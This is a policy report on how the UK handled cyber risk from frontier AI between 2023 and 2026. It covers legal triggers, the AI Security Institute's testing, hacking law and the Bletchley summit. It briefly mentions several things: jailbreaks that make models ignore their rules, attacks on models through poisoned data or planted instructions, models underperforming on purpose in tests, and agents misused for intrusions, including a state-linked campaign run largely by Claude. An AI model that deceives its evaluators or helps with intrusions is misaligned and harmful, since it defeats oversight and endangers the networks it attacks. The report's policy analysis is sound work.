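# How the UK has handled cyber risk from frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

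## Legal triggers, testing and the UK bodies responsible for cyber risk

Frontier AI is the UK government's term for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day. Since October 2023, ministers have named cyberattack as one of the main dangers of these models. They set up a state body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test the models. In July 2024 they also promised a law on the companies that develop the most powerful ones, but they had not introduced it by 6 December 2026. Parliament was instead considering a wider measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, to which the government had added a clause on AI in October 2026.

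Much of the argument about the UK's record is about the difference between knowing what a model can do and having to act on that knowledge. To follow it, a reader needs to know a little law and roughly which government bodies do what.

### How a model can help an attacker

An attacker needs a way into a computer system, such as a flaw in its software, a badly configured machine, or an employee who will give up a password. A general-purpose model can help with all of these. It can search code for mistakes that would let an outsider take control, write or adapt malicious programs, and draft phishing messages, which trick people by appearing to come from someone they trust.

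The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, judged in its assessment of the threat up to 2027 that the most significant development would "highly likely" be the use of AI to find flaws and write code to exploit them. According to ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*, which summarises the assessment, the agency expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions over two years by improving techniques that attackers already used, rather than through a wave of new kinds of attack.

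An AI agent, which uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human involvement, can also carry out the stages of an attack in sequence. Expert Insights reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* that by 2026 AISI had found the best models could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks unaided.

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then repair it, so a law that simply banned the capability would take a useful tool away from defenders. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* describes the guidance that the NCSC has issued to network defenders on both uses.

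### Four kinds of legal trigger

A statutory trigger is a condition written into law that, when met, gives someone a duty or the state a power. For example, a business must register for value added tax once its turnover passes a set figure. Rules on AI and cyber security could use at least four kinds of condition, illustrated here with invented examples.

Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is the simplest legal trigger to apply. Suppose a law required developers to notify a minister before training any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer could work out in advance whether the rule applied, without testing the model. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in hacking skill, and better training methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold.

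A capability trigger depends on what the model can do. For example, a law might require developers to get a regulator's approval of their safeguards before releasing any model that can take over a simulated company network unaided. This kind of trigger targets the danger directly, but it needs someone to run the test, a definition of success that will stand up in court, and a way to deal with models that perform worse in testing than they could.

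An incident trigger imposes a legal duty only after something has happened. For example, a company whose AI agent breaks into another organisation's network might have to report it to a regulator within 24 hours. There is less to dispute because the break-in has already occurred, but the report comes too late to protect the first victim and can only help others.

A role trigger depends on what an organisation does for the public. For example, a law might require every company that supplies drinking water to more than half a million people to let an inspector into its control rooms once a year. That duty would apply whether or not an attacker would use AI, and regardless of what the AI's developer had done.

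### What a test result does

A test result is evidence, and it restricts a developer only if a law attaches a consequence to it. For example, AISI might test an unreleased model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for such trials, and find that it takes control of the whole network. AISI would then tell the developer and inform ministers. Without a law that applied to the result, the developer could postpone the release, add safeguards, or release the model the next morning. Under the invented capability trigger above, the same result would stop the release.

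In January 2026 ministers were asked in a parliamentary question what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged a serious risk. The question was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the same problem of powers applies to cyberattacks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the technology ministry, Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that the government believed in regulating AI "at the point of use". He mentioned procurement law, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and legislation on chemical and biological incidents, but named no power to hold back a model. Six months earlier, in *AI Security Institute*, Feryal Clark (2025) had answered a question about giving the institute statutory powers without promising any.

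The tests still have an effect. In March 2026 Narayan said, in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in models, which laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic had then addressed before release. The evidence for this is the minister's own account, which included no figures. The testing is also voluntary, so a developer could refuse access. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, thought voluntary access was too weak a basis for testing. MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) that the group wanted a regulator able to compel access for testing and to set conditions for public release.

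### Who does what

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside government. According to its website, its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it has more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". The government announced the institute's original form in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023). The institute "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation", according to a document published by the UK Parliament. It cannot fine companies, require them to hand over models or block releases.

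AISI also has no guaranteed source of information about incidents. In March 2026, Narayan answered a question about how it receives systematic information on incidents involving autonomous AI in critical national infrastructure, the assets and systems on which the country most depends. He pointed to close collaboration with developers and did not mention a duty to report incidents.

The NCSC deals with attacks on actual networks. It publishes threat assessments and guidance, and it helps when a serious attack occurs. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister said that the agency had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, more than twice as many as the year before. Its advice carries weight because of its expertise, but it is not a regulator. A company that ignores its guidance breaks no law by doing so, though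 a sector regulator may hold the lapse against the company under the regulator's own rules.

Until July 2026 the technology ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It made policy on AI and cyber security, housed AISI and drafted the bills. Ministers can put legislation before Parliament and make detailed rules where an existing Act allows it, but they cannot create new duties just by announcing them.

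Twelve sector regulators enforce the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the cyber security rules for essential services. *Security of Network and Information Systems* (2018), guidance from DCMS, the culture and digital department at the time, lists their responsibilities, which include identifying the operators in each sector, monitoring compliance and imposing monetary penalties. Their powers apply to the companies in their sectors. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, deals more directly with AI developers. After agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic hit outside organisations in 2026, it said that it regularly engaged with both companies as a supervisor and was monitoring developments, according to ITPro's *Reports* (2026). But its remit is personal data, and a model can be very good at breaking into computers without infringing anyone's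 privacy.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and cyber policy went to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. According to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026), this separated AI security work from the cyber brief for the first time, although Burnham kept Liz Lloyd, the minister steering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an Institute for Government comment, Heloise Dunlop called the change a mistake and warned that coordination across three departments would be much harder. The split is awkward for handling cyber risk from AI because the people who test the models now work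 for a different department from the people responsible for the cyber security bill.

### The law already in force in 2023

When the government began to write about frontier AI in 2023, two older laws already covered most aspects of cyberattack. One punishes attackers, and the other requires the operators of important services to protect themselves.

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is the main UK law against hacking. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. It rises to five if the intruder intends to commit a further serious crime, and to ten for unauthorised acts that intentionally or recklessly impair a computer. Section 3ZA, in force since 2015, covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to, for example, the economy or the supply of food and water.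 The maximum sentence under that section is 14 years, or life if the act threatens lives or national security.

Someone who uses an AI model to break into a computer is as guilty under the Computer Misuse Act as someone who types every command. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, explains that an offender living abroad can still be prosecuted if the target is in the UK. The Act is harder to apply when no person intended the attack, because these offences require someone to know that the access or act is unauthorised. That knowledge is missing if an AI agent enters a third party's network while its operator believes it is still in a test environment.

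Section 3A deals with the supply of tools, and on its face it might seem to catch the developer of a model with hacking skills. There are three ways to commit the offence:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article, intending it to be used for computer misuse
- supplying or offering an article, believing that it is likely to be used for computer misuse
- obtaining an article in order to use it for computer misuse, or to supply it for that use.

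An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, so a model very probably counts. The mental element, the state of mind that the prosecution must prove, is harder to establish. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant does not intend its customers to commit crimes with it. Belief is more arguable, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users may be quite certain that a few of them will misuse the product. It is unclear whether misuse by a few makes the product "likely to be used" for an offence.

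The Act does not define "likely". The CPS tells prosecutors that mere suspicion by the supplier is not enough, and that they should consider what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. They should also ask whether the article was developed solely for computer misuse, sells widely through legitimate channels, has a large base of users and is widely used for lawful purposes. All of these factors favour the supplier of a mainstream AI model. The guidance does not bind courts, and someone who retrained a model to break into computer systems and sold it on a criminal forum would be in a very different position, much closer to Parliament's intended target, the market in malware and "hacker tools". The guidance includes few section 3A cases. In one, Lewys Martin admitted offences connected with attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and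 Kent Police, and went to prison for two years.

Section 3A also does not require developers to test a model or report the results. If anything, a company that had never examined its model's hacking ability would be at less legal risk under the section, because it would have less basis for any belief about how that ability would be used.

Defenders also object to the Act because it can expose security researchers to prosecution for work done in good faith. When the government set out plans for reform in May 2026, Computer Weekly quoted an industry argument that a public-interest defence was the minimum defenders needed to use AI tools at scale. The Record reported that officials worried a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover.

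The *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, or NIS Regulations, instead use the kind of role trigger described above. A company automatically becomes an "operator of essential services", and must tell its regulator, if it provides a listed essential service, relies on network and information systems to do so and passes a threshold for that service. In 2023 the regulations covered transport, energy, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) called them the UK's only cross-sector cyber security legislation.

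The duties appear in Part 3 of the regulations, *Operators of essential services*. An operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, taking into account the state of the art, to protect its systems and limit the effect of incidents. It must also notify its regulator of incidents that significantly disrupt the service. So UK law already had an incident trigger in 2023, but it applied only to organisations that met the role trigger. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the company that built the agent would not.

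Even within essential services, the regulations left gaps. DSIT acknowledged that they had no targeted means of dealing with weaknesses among critical suppliers, and cited a 2024 attack on a supplier to London hospitals that led to more than 11,000 appointments and procedures being postponed. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover some of those suppliers, but it leaves the position of AI developers roughly unchanged. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in February 2026 that the bill "does not specifically bring large language models or AI companies into scope". A hospital that uses such a model would have to manage the risk to it from hackers.

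### How a bill becomes law

Governments usually announce their plans for legislation in the King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament. An announcement in the speech has no legal force. The government must then introduce a bill, and both the House of Commons and the House of Lords must pass it. In each House, members debate the principle at second reading, examine the text clause by clause in committee, consider further amendments, and vote on the whole bill at third reading. The two Houses settle any differences over wording, and the bill becomes an Act when the King gives royal assent.

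The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows how long this can take. The government promised it in the King's Speech of July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025. By early January 2026 it had reached second reading in the Commons, with committee stage to follow, according to Comms Council UK (2026). The later Commons stages took place in June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records several amendments defeated then, including a proposed register of hostile state actors, which fell by 258 votes to 151. The Lords held their second reading in July and were due to start examining the bill line by line in September, according to The Record. In early December the bill was still before Parliament.

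An Act often leaves the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers the Act gives them. Parliament can normally accept or reject these rules but cannot amend them. The NIS Regulations are themselves secondary legislation. Making such rules is quicker than passing a new Act, which appeals to governments trying to keep up with a changing technology, but duties can start later than the Act itself. If an Act only allows ministers to write a trigger later, no duty that depends on that trigger applies until they do. The October 2026 amendment on AI follows this pattern. Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that the government said secondary legislation and consultation with industry would come afterwards.

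## The 2023 discussion paper and the Bletchley Declaration

In late October 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published three papers on what the most advanced AI models could do and what harm they might cause. It wrote them for the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted the following week at Bletchley Park. In the government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the UK "the first country in the world to formally summarise the risks". The release listed cyberattacks by non-state actors among the summit's main subjects, a description that leaves out hackers who work for governments, who are often the most capable.

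The set consisted of the UK government's main discussion paper, *Frontier AI* (2023), and two annexes. The government added a third annex, with scenarios for 2030, in April 2025. Officials wrote the main paper to inform discussions at the summit and stated on its web page that it "does not represent government policy". The annexes were not policy either, but the papers show what the government believed about AI and hacking when it chose to build up testing before it legislated.

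### Attackers and defenders in the main paper

Eight outside experts commented on the main paper. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about AI. The government said that the paper did not represent the experts' views.

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* said the technology was "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks" as models got better at programming. Officials expected faster, larger and more effective intrusions, mostly through methods attackers already used, such as phishing messages tailored to the victim and malware that copies itself.

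An inexperienced attacker could ask a model to suggest techniques, criticise a plan or find information about a target. Some models had safeguards against such requests, but users often got round them with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. Officials thought that models gave inexperienced attackers limited help in 2023, because they often invented facts or gave useless answers, but expected this help to increase. Skilled attackers mainly saved time. AI had already helped people write viruses that keep changing to avoid detection, work that would previously have taken experts much longer.

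Some of the paper's evidence was thin. Its claim that criminals were using ChatGPT to rewrite malware in other programming languages was based on what users of underground forums had said about themselves, as reported by the security company Check Point. Its example of a new attack technique, malware that stays harmless until it recognises its intended victim, came from DeepLocker, a demonstration at a security conference in 2018. That was four years before ChatGPT came out, so it was not evidence about the general-purpose models the paper covered. The claims about social engineering (tricking people into giving access) had better support. Criminals were already using AI for scams and to steal login details, and the paper cited the government's 2023 survey of security breaches for its statement that most attackers got in by deceiving someone.

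Officials expected future AI to allow attacks on a larger scale by replacing human effort, and to act too quickly for human defenders to keep up. They wrote that AI development "may result in systems" able to carry out cyberattacks on the internet autonomously, but gave no date or probability. They were particularly concerned about models that could copy themselves to other machines or improve their own methods of exploiting flaws, and cited early tests of such abilities by ARC Evals, a research group since renamed METR.

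Officials also thought AI "highly likely" to help defenders spot unusual activity, scan systems for weaknesses and deal with malicious insiders. But they warned that defence might lag behind attack in the short term, because finding and repairing flaws with AI might require much more capable models than existed in 2023. They called the eventual balance between attackers and defenders uncertain. A government that cannot tell which side a capability will help more has a much stronger case for measuring it than for restricting it.

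The paper also covered attacks on AI systems themselves. An attacker could corrupt a model's training data, hijack its output with planted instructions, or extract sensitive information from it. Officials wrote that developers would need to invest much more in their own security to keep out the best-resourced attackers, who could use and modify a stolen model without anyone noticing.

Elsewhere in the paper, officials described conditions that usually lead people to call for regulation. Safety testing was "ad-hoc" and lacked established standards. Companies might spend too little on safety because the public would bear much of the harm and competitors might get ahead. Governments had little capacity to check the models themselves. But officials concluded only that more research was necessary and did not propose a law.

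### Annex B's forecast for 2025

*Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is much shorter and more definite. It has no named author, but a footnote in the main paper credits it to HM Government. Officials drew on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion, and left out military uses. They did not list their sources, so outside readers cannot tell which judgements came from secret intelligence and which from published work.

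Annex B does at least put numbers on its words. It includes the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. Three of its judgements on cyber risk look like this when the ranges are written out:

| Judgement about the period to 2025 | Term used | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will keep making it easier for less sophisticated attackers to do things they previously could not | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
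| Criminals' use of generative AI will make scams, ransomware and data theft more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |

Officials used "unlikely" to mean at least a one-in-four, and perhaps a one-in-three, chance of fully automated hacking by 2025. The word sounds more reassuring than that in ordinary English, and the chance is high for something that could affect almost every organisation with an internet connection. It is also hard to judge whether the forecast came true, because Annex B does not define "fully automate" and officials gave the deadline as "by 2025" in some places and "over the next 18 months" in others. Eighteen months from publication would have ended in April 2025.

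The forecast was correct, but only narrowly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, and some of the login details that the model reported obtaining did not work.

Officials described experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection as "significantly less mature" than AI-written phishing. This was a reasonable description of 2023, but by the time the NCSC assessed the threat up to 2027, finding flaws had become its main concern. Annex B also included a judgement that criminals would be less likely to succeed in using AI to create novel malware. Its coverage of defenders was little more than a statement that generative AI would improve digital defences too.

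In January 2024 the NCSC, the government's cyber specialists, backed the central claim that AI would mostly strengthen existing threats. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years.

In Annex B, officials also warned that governments were highly likely to lack full insight into what private companies were developing, which would limit their ability to reduce the risks. They described regulation around the world as incomplete and highly likely to be failing to anticipate future developments. The government started with access to companies' models, which would help with the lack of insight, but only new rules could fill the gaps in regulation.

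### The scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives ministers scientific advice, wrote the other two annexes. For *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), it consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, including academics and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials from the NCSC and GCHQ also contributed. The paper is labelled "Not a statement of government policy" at the top.

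Annex A contains little technical detail on cyberattacks. GO-Science expected future models to increase the scale of the risks already visible in 2023, including help with cyberattacks. It set out five scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities, because it intended them to test policies, not to predict the future.

In one scenario, "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers in the late 2020s combine several AI systems into agents that can plan and complete long tasks. Some people immediately use them for malicious purposes, and attacks on infrastructure and public services become much more frequent and severe. The agents are hard to control because anyone can obtain the software. In another scenario, "AI 'Wild West'", the models are only moderately capable, but there are so many suppliers and so much misuse that cyberattacks and fraud are starting to overwhelm some organisations.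 So GO-Science thought serious harm was plausible even if the technology improved slowly.

Annex A's short list of possible safeguards is its most relevant part for the later argument about legislation. The list includes a requirement to report the training of large models, compulsory safety assessments and transparency measures. A duty to report large training runs would be a compute trigger, and a safety assessment could form part of a capability trigger. GO-Science listed these as options and did not recommend that ministers adopt them. It also identified the lack of an agreed way to measure a model's most dangerous characteristics as an obstacle.

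GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which became Annex C, developed the same five scenarios at greater length. It is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. By then GO-Science had consulted more than 70 experts. GO-Science began with five major uncertainties about AI, such as how capable and how widely available the models would be, and imagined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts voted to help choose the final five. It assumed that the UK would introduce no new policies, so that officials could test their own ideas against each scenario.

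GO-Science cited an NCSC warning that AI was likely to amplify existing threats and that criminals were already using it to write better phishing emails. It also cited the NCSC's view that AI could help defenders detect and prioritise attacks, find vulnerabilities and write more secure code, but it left open whether defenders would have the skills and money to use these tools. GO-Science suggested that policymakers also prepare for an unlikely but serious shock in which a security breach at a leading AI company makes its models available to anyone.

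GO-Science went further than the earlier papers on what the state might have to do. It wrote that if the most capable models were open source, policymakers would need to consider ways to track, control or shut them down after release, particularly in the event of large-scale cyberattacks. It also asked whether rigorous safety testing could become "a precondition for deployment", which would be a capability trigger. The public did not see the document for 15 months.

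These scenarios were soon out of date. In 2023 GO-Science had described AutoGPT, an early AI agent, as a program that frequently got stuck in a loop. In June 2026, working with AISI and DSIT, it published a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*. *AI Scenarios 2030* cited METR's estimate that the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours around 50 per cent of the time, compared with tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. It warned that, without government intervention, AI-enabled cyberattacks could cause significant harm even if capabilities did not improve dramatically. Like its predecessors, it was not a statement of policy.

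### Sunak's case for waiting

Sunak set out the government's policy in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023. He warned that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks and fraud. He said the only people testing the safety of new models worked for the organisations developing them, which had an incentive to build the best models as quickly as possible. He said the country should not rely on these organisations "marking their own homework", and argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

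His answer was "not to rush to regulate", a phrase that CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* put in its headline alongside the warning about cyberattacks. He called a general presumption in favour of innovation a point of principle, and he asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He wanted the state to learn about the models first. The government had already committed £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI, and he announced that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models.

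The practical argument was a good one against an immediate capability trigger. GO-Science had just reported that there were no agreed measurements to base a trigger on, so Parliament might have written a benchmark into law that meant little a year later.

It was less convincing against other kinds of legal trigger. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the developer can report what it knows without understanding exactly how the model works. A trigger based on training compute requires even less knowledge of what a model can do. On 30 October, four days after Sunak's speech, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it shows that a government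 could draft such a rule with what it knew in 2023.

In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a tightly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech, and warned that the UK could otherwise be left behind by laws made elsewhere. The King's Speech on 7 November contained no general AI bill.

### What the Bletchley Declaration committed countries to

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Both the United States and China signed it, which was probably the summit's main diplomatic achievement.

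The Bletchley Declaration says that substantial risks could arise from intentional misuse of frontier models or from problems in controlling them, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. The signatories were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and also mentioned disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

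The declaration gave no further detail on cyberattacks. It set no level of hacking ability at which a model would be too dangerous to release, and it contained no request for companies or governments to report incidents.

The signatories agreed to identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each country would also develop its own policies to deal with those risks, which could include better tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector. The signatories also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

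The declaration is a political statement that is not legally binding and has no means of enforcement. It allowed national approaches to differ and recommended that countries consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. The AI companies did not sign it. The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit harmful capabilities. But a developer that ignored this would face no penalty, and a government could keep to the declaration without passing any law. Sunak could therefore sign it without changing the policy he had announced a week earlier.

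### The roundtables and the testing agreement

Ministers, researchers and company representatives also met in smaller groups on the first day, and the chairs' summaries give a little more detail on cyber risk. Participants in the roundtable on misuse thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and its equivalents made it slightly easier for less sophisticated people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. They expected the risk to grow as models improved, and thought that governments also needed to act because the companies' own safeguards would not be enough.

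This was close to the view in the main discussion paper, which had described the help available to attackers in 2023 as limited. The chair of another roundtable, on what developers should do, addressed regulation more directly, reporting that companies' safety policies were only a baseline and did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. The chair's summary is weak evidence of how many participants agreed, and it did not oblige any government to act.

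On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to discuss testing. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The tests would cover capabilities that could harm national security, safety or society, which could include hacking. The governments also said they wanted to invest in their own testing capacity, share results with other countries where relevant and eventually develop common standards.

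Sunak presented the agreement as a way to stop companies marking their own homework. It made a real change by letting outsiders set the tests and judge the results. But critics could still make the same objection, because the agreement was voluntary and a company could decide how long before release to hand over a model, how much access to give and what to do about the results.

Starting with a voluntary arrangement made sense because the UK had only just begun to recruit specialist testers, and a bill to compel access could have taken a year or more to pass. A cooperative company might also offer support that would be hard to specify in law, such as help from its engineers or a version of the model with its safeguards removed. These benefits depended on whether companies cooperated once the new institute began asking for access.

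## The first cyber tests and voluntary commitments, November 2023 to the end of 2024

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, spent its first months hiring researchers and building tests. It published no results until May 2024. Before then, the NCSC assessed how much AI would help attackers, and ministers explained when they might regulate the companies that built the models.

### The NCSC's assessment of January 2024

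On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the following two years. The report drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research. It used the same probability yardstick as Annex B, so "almost certainly" again meant at least 95 per cent, and "realistic possibility" meant 40 to 50 per cent.

The NCSC was almost certain that attacks would increase in volume and impact, but it expected AI to help some attackers much more than others. It divided attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would improve each group's abilities at each stage of an attack, on a four-point scale of minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

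| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers and criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
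| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The least skilled attackers had the most to gain from AI, mainly because a model could write a convincing message without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing. The NCSC thought this would probably add to the global threat from ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. It was also almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay.

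The NCSC expected AI to help less with writing malware. A model might produce malware that security filters missed, but only if someone had trained it on good examples of working exploits. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had enough examples to do this. It judged advanced uses of AI in general "unlikely" before 2025.

When a company releases an update to fix a flaw, attackers can target organisations that have not yet installed it. Defenders already had less and less time to install updates, and the NCSC warned that AI was highly likely to make the problem worse by helping attackers find vulnerable machines faster.

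All of this assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years. The NCSC recommended keeping that assumption under review, because a breakthrough could change how attackers developed malware and exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker. It also said more work was needed to understand how far AI would help defenders.

The assessment gave ministers little reason to hurry a law on AI developers. Better phishing by unskilled criminals was a problem, but regulating a handful of companies would not obviously have solved it, because models already on the market could write convincing emails.

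### The government's conditions for binding rules

On 6 February 2024 the government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a consultation on its plans for AI. The government kept its policy of asking existing regulators to apply general principles in their own sectors, without a new law. But it also examined the case for "new responsibilities" on developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements* (2024) reported that this was the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

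General-purpose models were difficult to fit into the existing system. As the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *A principles-based approach* (2024), they have so many uses that no single regulator is clearly responsible for them, so some risks might fall outside every regulator's remit. According to *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, any binding rules would fill such gaps and apply to a very small number of companies.

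Ministers would consider binding measures if they had found a targeted way to reduce the risk and existing safeguards were no longer adequate. They would legislate only if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively and existing legal powers could not deal with the problem. They also had to be confident that a law would not unduly hold back innovation and competition.

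According to Mayer Brown's summary, the government was cautious because even highly targeted measures could fail to address the risks or quickly become outdated if ministers introduced them too soon. Mondaq's *UK government response to AI regulation consultation* reports that the government would legislate when "confident that it's the right thing to do".

These were conditions for deciding to write a law, and had no legal force themselves. None specified a test score, a level of hacking skill or a type of incident that would oblige ministers to act. All of them could have been met without anyone outside government being able to prove it. The condition about voluntary measures was the easiest to check from outside, because companies had already promised to let governments test their models.

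In the response, the UK government repeated its 2023 warning about cyberattacks by less sophisticated attackers and said it was reviewing how far criminal law covered offences committed with AI. It also planned to ask for views on a code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which would address attacks on AI systems rather than attacks carried out with AI.

Cooley expected the government to publish an update on the new responsibilities by the end of 2024. Sunak lost the general election in July, and the decision passed to a Labour government with its own plans for a law.

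### How AISI tested a model's hacking skills

AISI's job included testing models before and after their release, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. The simplest kind of test was a set of questions. According to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from the US standards agency NIST, another AI model usually graded the answers, which were then checked by a person who knew the correct ones. Questions are quick and cheap, but a model that can describe an attack perfectly may still be unable to carry it out, so AISI's published cyber results for 2024 came from practical exercises.

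Most of these were capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The organiser hides a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a practice system. A competitor can reach it only by completing a task, such as decoding a protected file or exploiting a flaw in a website. The flag proves that the competitor completed the task, and a computer can check it instantly.

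AISI also set longer agent tasks, which it graded by how long a skilled person would need. Many of these tested general software engineering, but some were close to cybercrime. In one, which would take a human expert about an hour, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that would steal users' access keys.

The "DNS Cache Poisoning" task shows how a capture-the-flag test worked. It was part of the test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that UK AISI and its American counterpart, US AISI, ran together in October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A DNS server looks up the numerical address that matches a website's name and keeps recent answers in a cache. An attacker who plants a false answer there can send visitors to a machine of the attacker's choice. The model had to do this on a practice network.

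Specialists wrote the exercise privately, so the model was less likely to have seen the solution in its training data. The task's creator proposed a difficulty level for each skill, and an AISI researcher adjusted the ratings for consistency with other tasks. This exercise needed network skills at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. AISI kept its instructions short. A typical prompt gave the address where the flag was hidden and asked whether the model could find it.

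A program sent the model the instructions, a list of its tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command. The program ran that command in an isolated environment, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This loop continued until the model succeeded or reached its limit. The tools included a command line, a code editor, Python and Ghidra, a tool for working out what a compiled program does.

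AISI gave the model ten attempts at each task. An attempt succeeded only if the model submitted the correct flag, with no partial credit. The score, called Pass@10, is the share of tasks the model solved at least once.

Claude failed all ten attempts at DNS Cache Poisoning. An AISI specialist then worked through the task with the model to see how much help it needed. Claude found every device on the network and, once it understood the task, made a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with help. The automated score was zero, the same as for a model that could not even start the task.

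Pass@10 is also generous because it requires only one success in ten attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can keep trying at little risk, but less so where each failure might alert the victim. US AISI listed the ability to evade defensive systems among the things future tests should cover.

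### The results of May 2024

AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covered tests of five publicly available models. It identified them only by colours, so customers could not use the results to choose a safer product, though AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders also did not know whether AISI had had access to the latest versions.

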